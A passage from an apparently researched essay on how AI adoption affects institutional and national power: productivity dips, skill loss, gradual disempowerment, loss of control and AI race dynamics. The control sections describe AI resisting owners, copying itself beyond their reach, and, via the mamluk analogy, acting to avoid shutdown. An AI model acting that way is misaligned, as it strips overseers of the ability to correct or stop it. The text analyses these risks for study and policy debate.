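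The error later reverses. Once the agents work well and Marlow writes 1,300 reports a week, its productivity seems 30% higher than at the start. Part of that rise is a return on the uncounted year of preparation. The J-curve therefore overstates both the early loss and the later gain.

Some of the early loss can be real, though. Staff may work more slowly while they learn a new system, or have to run the old and new systems side by side. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites research on American manufacturers whose AI tools clashed with existing practices at first, and which did better after investing in data, training and new processes.

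The theory is easy to abuse because a company halfway through a sound reorganisation and one that has wasted its money may have identical accounts, and the managers of both can say they are at the bottom of the J. To tell them apart, an outsider has to look at what the money bought. If Marlow had spent the year paying for agents while its assessors worked exactly as before, there would be no reason to expect a later gain.

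The dip can also reduce a group's power, even if the later climb is certain. During its year of preparation, Marlow has 10% fewer reports to sell, and a rival that delays adopting AI could use that year to win Marlow's customers. A company with little cash may go bankrupt before its investment pays off, and an army that reorganises during a crisis may have to fight when it is weakest. Large reserves, beyond the money needed for the AI itself, therefore help a group adopt AI.

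Hiring people who have been through a reorganisation elsewhere might shorten the dip. Wang and colleagues used 460 million job records to trace how AI workers moved between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment, but gained little when they hired from other firms. This is probably because the workers from the experimental firms had learned how to fit AI to a business as well as how to build it. The records end before AI agents came into wide use, so the finding may not apply to companies that rent agents and employ few AI specialists.

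### One fast step in a slow process

Even a group that has mastered its AI may find that one much faster step does little for the whole. Suppose a bank needs ten hours of staff time to handle a loan application. Drafting the assessment takes four hours, and collecting documents, reviewing the draft and approving the loan take six. AI then makes drafting ten times faster, so it takes 0.4 hours. The whole process now takes 6.4 hours instead of ten:

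10 ÷ (6 + 0.4) ≈ 1.56

Making drafting ten times faster makes the bank only about 1.56 times faster. Even if drafting took no time, the bank would be only 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it.

The bank will not get even the 1.56-fold gain unless it reorganises. Suppose it has 100 employees, with 40 drafting assessments and 60 doing everything else, and each team can handle 400 applications a week. With AI, the drafters could write 4,000 assessments a week, but the other team could still handle only 400. If the drafters work at full speed, the other team's queue grows by 3,600 applications a week, and the bank approves no more loans than before.

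To benefit, the bank has to move people. If it keeps seven drafters and retrains 33 to do the other work, it can handle 620 applications a week, close to the maximum of 625. The software is the same whether or not the bank moves them, so the entire gain comes from the move. But the 33 drafters may be bad at reviewing, or may not want to do it, and the head of drafting will lose most of a department. This is Horowitz's problem of status on a small scale. If the bank can't solve it, applications will be drafted faster but then wait in a queue for review.

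The bank could also use AI for the other steps. If AI made all of them ten times faster, the whole process would be ten times faster too. But bottlenecks slow a group down as long as some important steps are hard to automate, or the law or the group's own rules require people to do them.

### When the ingredients of power change

A group may also lose power because a new technology makes its existing strengths less valuable. In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021) criticise analysts who imagine that AI will simply make each side's aircraft and businesses "10 percent faster and stronger". They think a major innovation changes what power consists of, in three ways.

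A new technology can add ingredients to a state's power. Railways made steel important, engines did the same for oil, and nuclear weapons for uranium. Technology can also make an old ingredient matter more or less. Modern navies, for example, reduced the protection that an ocean gives. It can also change what states try to do. Before the Industrial Revolution, farms and workshops improved so slowly that conquest was one of the main ways to get richer. Afterwards a state could also grow by using new machines at home, so land was less worth conquering.

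Changing how much each resource counts can reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose country A scores 10 for its workforce and 2 for its computing power, and country B scores 5 and 6. If the workforce counts twice as much as computing, A leads by 22 to 16. If computing counts twice as much, B leads by 17 to 14, though neither country's resources have changed. Daniels and Chang would object to the numbers, since they argue that power depends on the contest and that nobody has found a universal measure of it. But they also describe innovations as changing the "coefficients" of power, which correspond to the weights in this example.

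For AI, Daniels and Chang identify computing power as one new ingredient and organisations adapted to AI as another. An adapted army, for example, would keep its data clean and usable by its systems, and would notice if an enemy tampered with it. It would also test its AI thoroughly, because faults in these systems are hard to predict. Daniels and Chang add that AI may increase the value of things a state already does for other reasons. Authoritarian governments that collect huge amounts of data on their own people might find that data more useful than before.

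Being good at adopting AI therefore does not guarantee relative power. A country could retrain its workers, reorganise its ministries and use AI very well, and still fall behind if its main strength had been a large educated workforce whose work AI can now do anywhere. It would probably fall even further behind if it refused AI, as it would if it refused any other useful technology that its rivals adopted.

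### If AI can do the reorganising

Ding, Horowitz and the J-curve economists all argue from past cases, in which people had to do the work of adapting to new technology. An AI agent might do that work itself, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. Wei and Solingen raised this possibility when they asked whether AI is a special case that replaces workers so quickly that its ability to multiply drives its diffusion.

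This objection most weakens Ding's emphasis on skills. In his theory, countries fall behind because they have too few ordinary engineers to adapt a new technology to thousands of businesses. Agents can now do much of that work. They can clean up a bank's data, connect its old software to the new, and write a training course for its drafters. A country with poor engineering schools could in principle rent agents to do the work of the engineers it lacks. Schneider gave a less radical reason to expect faster diffusion, which is that investors already know how to finance new technologies and understand how much money they can make from them.

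In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will still take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They argue that people, organisations and laws can change only so fast, however good the technology becomes. This limit is tightest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is software that hospitals bought to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in actual use. Hospitals found this out only by using it on real patients, and smarter software would not have shortened the wait to see how those patients' illnesses developed.

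Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. An agent that redesigns a bank's approval process has to learn which rules the staff really follow, which customers get exceptions and why. When asked, the staff may not know how to explain these things, and those who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to try.

Their reply is convincing about obstacles that come from caution, law or conflicts of interest. An agent can draw up a plan that leaves the bank with seven drafters, but it can't make the head of drafting agree to it. The reply is less convincing about a shortage of skilled people, which Ding considers the most important obstacle. If agents remove that shortage, past delays of four or five decades are a poor guide to AI, even if some delay remains.

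New groups can also avoid many of these obstacles because they have no old structure to change. A company that starts out with agents has no drafters to retrain and doesn't lose output while reorganising, so it may take customers from the bank while the bank is still debating what to do. This is the competitive pressure that Dafoe described. It is strongest in markets that are easy to enter, such as software or advertising. Banks and hospitals need licences, and a national army has no domestic competitors, so Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timetable is more plausible in these fields.

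An established bank could try to keep up by letting its agents change the approval process without waiting for managers to understand each change. It would reorganise much faster, but its managers would soon be in charge of a process that none of them had designed.

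## The case that dependence weakens the adopter

A bank that lets AI agents redesign its loan approvals saves time with every change its managers accept. Some writers think such a bank may still end up weaker, because the time savings are immediate while the harm builds up unnoticed. They worry about dependence, meaning that a group could no longer do its work acceptably if it lost its AI. Their argument applies even when the AI has no hostile aims and works well, because people hand over more work to a system that does it well.

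### Skill without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in aircraft cockpits and process industries such as chemicals. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over, and that nobody can do this kind of monitoring well.

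An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level by hand with a few well-timed adjustments. A novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings back and forth. This sense of timing fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a novice. Yet he takes over only when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual. He also has no feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency rarely leaves time for this.

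Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company automates decisions because a computer makes them faster and better than people do, checking them as they happen is what Bainbridge called an "impossible task" for the operator.

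The damage may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still know much of what they learned, but their successors never learned it. Bainbridge thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short part of each shift, or practice on simulators, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

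Bainbridge wrote for engineers and saw these as problems to solve, not reasons to give up automation. She also assumed that people would take over whenever the machine failed. AI agents can now diagnose many faults themselves, so people need to step in less often. When people do step in, they face the cases the AI could not handle, and they have had even less practice than Bainbridge's operators.

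### Capability debt

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) extends this argument from operators to whole organisations. A company builds up what Rohde calls "capability debt" when it maintains its output by running down the skills, checking and apprenticeships that its work depends on. The process begins when AI produces work that looks as good as the staff's. Managers conclude that AI has replaced the staff's abilities and hire fewer people. The remaining staff spend more of their time checking, people who retire take unwritten knowledge with them, and few juniors learn the trade. The company produces as much as before but is less able to handle anything unusual.

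Suppose five of the 100 assessors at Marlow Claims, the invented company, retire every year. Marlow doesn't replace them because its agents draft the reports. After ten years it has 50 assessors who once learned to judge a damaged house themselves, and no trainees. Its wage bill has fallen every year, but its accounts don't show the lost expertise. Without the agents, it could write at most half as many reports as it did before it had them, and it would need years to train more assessors.

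Rohde relies on other people's research and has no new data. Much of that research covers programming tools from 2025 or earlier, which struggled with large programs. Agents have since become much better, so some of the checking he counts as a drawback is no longer necessary. Better agents don't bring back the apprenticeships, though, and they make it easier for managers to believe they can do without juniors. The more serious doubt is whether adopters will ever need the skills they lose, since Marlow simply saves money if it never has to work without its agents.

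Some groups have to work without their AI, for example because a scandal forces them to withdraw it or the vendor stops offering it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that switching a system off rarely restores what was there before. The staff are out of practice, and their routines still follow the old system's categories. The system's mistaken classifications remain in the records and influence later decisions. The public may distrust the organisation long after the system has gone, and the people it harmed may still be waiting for someone to accept responsibility.

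Frimpong's best-documented case comes from the Netherlands. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. A government can evidently lose authority because of a system it no longer uses, although the inquiry also condemned the tax authority's own conduct. The case is not evidence of lost skill, for which Frimpong relies on Bainbridge and later research on automation.

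### A model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate when a loss of skill becomes irreversible. Their model follows two quantities that range from 0 to 1. *H* is people's skill as a share of full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill changes at this rate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning, which comes only from the tasks people still do themselves (1 − D). People learn faster if they already have some skill (H) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small number that lets people learn a little even when they start with no skill. The second part represents forgetting, which increases with delegation at a speed set by β.

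Suppose α and β are both 0.05, ε is 0.01 and people start with a skill of 0.8. If they delegate a tenth of their tasks, learning adds about 0.007 per unit of time and forgetting removes 0.004, so their skill grows. If they delegate half, learning adds 0.004 and forgetting removes 0.02, so their skill declines.

A second equation describes how much people delegate:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

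Here *K* is the AI's skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. Together the equations can produce a vicious circle in which delegation lowers people's skill, and they delegate more as the AI's lead grows. As long as *K* is below 1, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with total delegation. People's starting point determines which one they reach.

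Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people, with some random variation. When the AI's skill was below 0.80, the people's skill stayed above 0.80. It settled at about 0.59 when the AI's skill was 0.85, and at 0.16 when the AI's was 0.90. The researchers put the threshold near 0.85, where a small improvement in the AI causes the steepest fall in human skill. They named the effect after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply for a prey species can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

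The 0.85 figure depends heavily on how the simulation begins. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so AI at 0.85 is just good enough to be worth using. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a skill of 0.95 with almost no delegation, skill stayed near 1 for every value of *K* below 1. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis. They fitted their rates of forgetting to measured losses of skill among students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation, but nobody has yet observed the sudden collapse.

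Their claim about recovery is weaker. They write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. In one place they estimate that people would need about 2,000 units of time to get from no skill to half of full skill, even without AI. They seem to have considered only the very slow start and ignored that learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving their equation gives about 92 units, and elsewhere in the paper they report recovery times of 28 to 78. If people forgot at the same rate as they learned, total delegation would take about 88 units to lower their skill from 0.8 to 0.01, so recovery need not be much slower than the loss. The equations do imply that recovery can't begin while people delegate everything. They also imply a slow start, because the model assumes that people need some skill to learn more. That assumption fits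 a profession that has lost all its teachers better than one that can still hire some.

Park and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps some tasks free of AI. With AI at 0.9, reserving 20% of tasks raised people's final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. That is still well below 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient, which took a reserve of 40% to reach. Outages also helped, with skill settling at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. The direction of these results follows from the assumption that people learn only by doing, and their size depends on the constants chosen. The results support Bainbridge's point about reliable systems only if that assumption is right.

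### Handing over decisions

Lost skill explains why a group might struggle without its AI, but not why leaders who see this coming would keep adopting it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, but they also warn of a "self-reinforcing dependence". In their account, AI first writes emails, then manages projects and whole departments, and eventually runs supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, and one that waits for human review falls behind. Eventually, switching the AI off would be as disruptive as shutting down a power grid, and people would no longer know how to run things themselves. Leaders give up control without ever deciding to, through many small decisions that each save time or money.

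Human review is slow partly because people argue, but law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, think that institutions need those arguments. They believe that courts, universities and newspapers adapt because people inside them object to rules and occasionally disobey. One of their examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and disobeyed orders by not reporting it. If AI makes the decisions, nobody may be in a position to object. When an insurer's AI rejects a medical bill, for instance, the patient may learn that she has to pay but not why.

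Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI weakens expertise whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, staff get less practice, and when it is wrong, they spend time finding and fixing its mistakes. People who consult AI instead of their colleagues also pass on less of what they know and get less practice settling disagreements.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes well beyond their evidence. Much of that evidence comes from studies of individual users and examples of bad automated decisions, rather than cases of institutions collapsing because of AI. They acknowledge that many institutions were already fragile and that slow, expensive ones also lose public trust. Some scholars they cite think AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent, provided that people remain accountable for decisions and staff can check that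 the system works. Hartzog and Silbey doubt such safeguards would last, because people under pressure to save time and money tend to weaken them. Their pessimism therefore depends as much on how organisations behave under pressure as on the technology.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people influence them deliberately by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But the researchers think it may matter more that these systems have always needed people in order to function. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that could do without people.

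In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending for about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose that income, and firms would lose this reason to make what they want. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Young people would stop learning trades they expected AI to take over, which would make AI even more necessary. Output might keep growing while less and less of it went to meeting people's wants.

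States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing wages and the things workers buy, a long general strike could bankrupt it. If that 80% came instead from the profits of AI companies, strikers could threaten only the remaining 20%. If AI also ran the police and the army, there would be no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state might go on serving people it no longer needed, but they would have fewer ways to force it to.

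In the past, when a culture produced an idea that ruined the communities that believed in it, the idea also lost the people who spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange ideas among themselves could keep spreading such an idea without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues don't expect these parts of society to keep one another in check. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, win more favourable rules and profit further. A remedy may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can afford to live, but they rely on the state for that income while the state no longer needs their taxes.

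After all this, a state could be richer and better armed than any state today, even though its citizens, and eventually its politicians, had lost their influence over it.

No data yet support the central steps of this argument, and it requires AI that can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If unrest or failing institutions held the technology back, the process might stall while economies and states still needed people.

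### Is AI different from electricity?

Groups already have technologies they can't do without. A modern hospital can't treat patients for long without electricity, and a modern government couldn't function without writing. Yet both technologies have made groups much stronger. Few people today could recite a long epic or light a fire without matches, but their societies are far more powerful than those in which such skills were common. Critics of the dependence argument can therefore say that it makes no sense to judge a group without its tools, since a bank's capability includes its AI just as an army's strength includes its rifles.

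People can also use the time AI saves to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this in a version of their model with two skills. When AI took over one skill and people put all the time saved into the other, their total capability rose slightly, but when AI was good at both, they lost both. The researchers give a similar reason why calculators did little harm. They estimate that a calculator replaces 1% of mental tasks, compared with 80% for AI. Both figures are rough guesses, but Kulveit and colleagues agree that most earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move on to more complex ones.

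The breadth of AI doesn't fully answer the objection, though. If a group's machines did everything well and always did what the group wanted, the group would keep its power even if its members lost all their skills. So the reply has to be that AI may not meet those conditions.

Dependence on AI weakens a group if somebody can take the AI away. Suppose an army with a strength of 100 adopts AI and reaches 150, but its officers get so out of practice that its strength would fall to 60 without the AI. If the AI works nine days out of ten, the army's average strength is 141, well above the original 100. But an enemy who can jam the AI will jam it before attacking, and will face an army of 60. Hospitals keep generators for power cuts, but a group that rents its AI may have no backup if the supplier cuts it off.

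A technology can also fail without anyone noticing. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which is hard to achieve with AI that can write a plausible report even when its figures are wrong.

Unlike electricity, AI can also decide which patients a hospital treats first. A hospital might get excellent results from such a system but be unable to change those priorities when its doctors disagree, leaving it with capability but not much power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, who can still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

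A hospital could try to meet all these conditions by having its doctors read a fifth of all scans without AI, keeping a contract with a second supplier and giving a committee the authority to overrule the AI's priorities. These precautions would make it more expensive to run every year than a hospital that took none of them, but most of their benefit would come only when something went wrong.

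## The case that uncontrolled AI takes power from its owner

A committee that can overrule a hospital's AI protects the hospital only if the AI obeys the committee. Some writers expect very capable AI to stop obeying its owners, or to work so far beyond their understanding that its obedience gives them little control. If they are right, any group that builds such a system loses power however well the system performs, starting with the group that wins the AI race.

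### Control inversion

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that simple AI gives power to whoever uses it, as any tool does. But as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, he expects it to "more and more absorb power". He argues that the first group to build superintelligence would control it only briefly, if at all, so being first would only determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

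Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the institute's newsletter issue that announced his essay, reports that more than 120,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it.

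By Aguirre's definition, people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can do five things:

1. understand what it is doing
2. change its goals
3. set limits on its behaviour
4. override its decisions
5. shut it down in an emergency

Losing one means of controlling an AI can make another useless. If a hospital's doctors can shut down the AI that ranks their patients but can't understand its rankings, they won't know when to shut it down.

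Aguirre treats control as separate from alignment. He points out that governments have put enormous effort into building control systems for their most powerful weapons, and he thinks AI developers should have to explain how they would control superintelligence.

Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not control such an AI. The first is that control would be a contest, because an AI with goals of its own has a reason to get around any limit that obstructs them. He expects people to lose that contest, whatever limits they start with, because the AI would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.

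His second argument applies even to a perfectly aligned system. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company. A 40-hour working week there lasts 48 minutes for her, so if her staff need 100 approvals a week, she has less than half a minute for each. In the account given by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well but find ways to bypass her so that the company can work at its own speed. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive".

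Shareholders are also much slower than the companies they own, and most of them know little about the business, yet they keep a good deal of control. They rely on auditors, directors and courts, which work about as fast as the managers they watch. The owner of a superintelligence could use other AI systems to watch it, but only if the owner could trust those systems and had some way to control them too.

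The third argument is that the conditions in which companies build AI make it harder to control. Competitors are racing, businesses save money by delegating more, and AI systems might copy themselves to places their owners can't reach. Even if reliable controls were possible, Aguirre expects these pressures to keep developers from using them properly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that "control is not taken; it is given away", and adds that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others.

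These arguments involve more than one kind of loss. In the first, the AI uses its owner's money, machines and information for purposes the owner rejects. In the second, the owner may get everything it asked for but no longer makes the decisions. Like the members of the invented political party who stopped writing their own programme, it has lost influence rather than wealth.

### Slave soldiers who took a throne

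In thirteenth-century Egypt, a ruler's most capable servants took power from his family. Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Saladin's Ayyubid dynasty, bought large numbers of young Turkic slaves from the steppe and had them trained as cavalry. These slave soldiers, or mamluks, had no relatives in Egypt and owed their position to the sultan, so they seemed more reliable than troops with other loyalties.

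Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and al-Salih died during the campaign. His mamluks helped destroy the French army and capture its king. A few weeks later they killed al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, who had begun to promote his own followers in their place. One of their commanders soon became sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The Ayyubids lost Egypt to the mamluks, the soldiers who had just saved it for them. Egypt itself did not become weaker, and its new rulers defeated a Mongol army in 1260 and later took the last crusader strongholds on the Syrian coast. The timing also suggests a parallel with AI. The mamluks struck when the new sultan tried to replace them, and an AI that wanted to keep operating would have the same reason to act before its owner switched it off.

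*Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, goes further and argues that a much smarter and better organised newcomer usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, in ways the earlier occupants can't undo. The mamluks are weak evidence for this general rule. Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century, often without losing their thrones, and the Ayyubids had relied on mamluks for decades. The Ottoman janissaries, also recruited as slaves, deposed several sultans but never replaced the dynasty, and a sultan destroyed them in 1826.

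The mamluks also differed from an AI in important ways. They already held the weapons, whereas an AI would first have to gain control of weapons, money or machines. They were only somewhat better at fighting than other soldiers and could not make copies of themselves. They wanted pay, land and rank, which a shrewder heir could have offered them. The case shows that excellent service and complete dependence on a master do not guarantee loyalty, but it is no basis for estimating how likely an AI is to rebel.

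### The Manhattan trap

Aguirre's argument will not persuade a government that is confident of keeping control, or that fears a rival's superintelligence more than its own. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address such a government by accepting its reasons for racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

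Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence makes sense only on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this advantage, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that if both are true, racing exposes a state to three dangers.

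The first is war. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman think that rivals would have good reason to attack such a project before it succeeded, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that were behind in the race regularly went to war with the leader. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because rivals keep pace if their spies can steal the work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

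Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. Rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the leading state has nobody to race against. The leading state might hide its progress, but the project would need enormous data centres and so much electricity that it would be hard to conceal. Or rivals might hold back from attacking because they expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

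Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but see less danger of war. They suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something as apparently harmless as computer research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Katzke and Futerman could reply that leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have no reason to race for it either.

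The second danger is loss of control. The case for racing assumes that AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, but a system that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm its owner's, so losing control of it would be as harmful as possible. A decisive advantage also makes that loss more likely, because it requires AI to improve so fast that rivals can't respond, which leaves very little time to develop new methods of control. Racing then pushes states to move money and researchers from safety to speed. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely the loss is. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might rise above all others, but that an AI that escaped "might itself become the hierarch".

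The third danger remains even if the state keeps control, because the few people who command the system could overpower everyone else in their own country, including its democratic institutions.

A state has to get past all three dangers to gain anything worth having. If it had an independent 75% chance of getting past each one, it would succeed only about 42% of the time.

The argument is hard to answer for anyone who wants superintelligence purely for self-defence. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so the argument is weaker against a government that would risk its own survival to dominate others. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" arguably goes beyond survival. The argument also has little force against a government that only wants a strong AI industry, but such a government doesn't need to race for superintelligence.

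### Two kinds of dilemma

People who favour racing often admit that everyone would be safer if nobody raced. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

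Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting their text. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is for the state choosing a row and the second is for its rival.

**Trust dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
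| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, a side gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Both sides can therefore settle into restraint or into a race, and neither would gain by being the only one to change. Raising the reward for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

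| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now racing is better in both columns. Even two states that trusted each other completely would race, and each would get 1 instead of 10. Only changing the payoffs, for instance through penalties, could stop them.

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, any chance above one in nine is enough, so inspections could provide that confidence without being perfect.

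Katzke and Futerman admit that a state would still race in some circumstances. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival will accept the 10% risk and build it. An agreement could change that decision only if it brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%.

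Arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could agree to limit AI in general, since armies and businesses use much the same systems throughout their work. They are more hopeful about an agreement to limit superintelligence, because building it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can observe, and because no economy yet depends on it. They concede that such an agreement would become harder if developers could spread the work over many small sites or do it with far less computing power.

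*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, but it doesn't grant that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the winner gains no such advantage, being second is less dangerous, and a state has less reason to race.

### Trading safety for speed

Developers can cut safety little by little, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat racing as a single choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability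 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, it gains *se*/µ for each unit of safety it gives up, because it becomes more likely to win and would rather win than see a rival succeed. It loses 1/*n* for each unit, because it would have won that often anyway and its victories are now more dangerous. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

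s = µ / (en)

If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

The next table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
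| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous too. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader has to cut safety enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Teams that know nothing about their own position have no particular rival to guard against. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's and enmity is 1, so a rival's victory is worth nothing to the loser. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.2, and it would prefer that almost 20% chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3, which raises the risk of disaster to 70%. Two teams that knew they were exactly level would abandon safety altogether.

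Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Reducing enmity helps in every version of the model. Halving it lowers the 60% risk in the table to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects.

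They also warn that secrecy can undermine trust. The teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, whereas real companies watch one another for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports on a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep adjusting their speed. Hiding capabilities makes it harder for these firms to keep to a safe pace. They can race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but won't race at all when it is high.

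In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a simple racing game were also more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead chose it less often, much as a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be safer when its lead is large. The results suggest that careful players become less careful when they start to lose, but a game played for small stakes can't show how a government or an AI company would behave.

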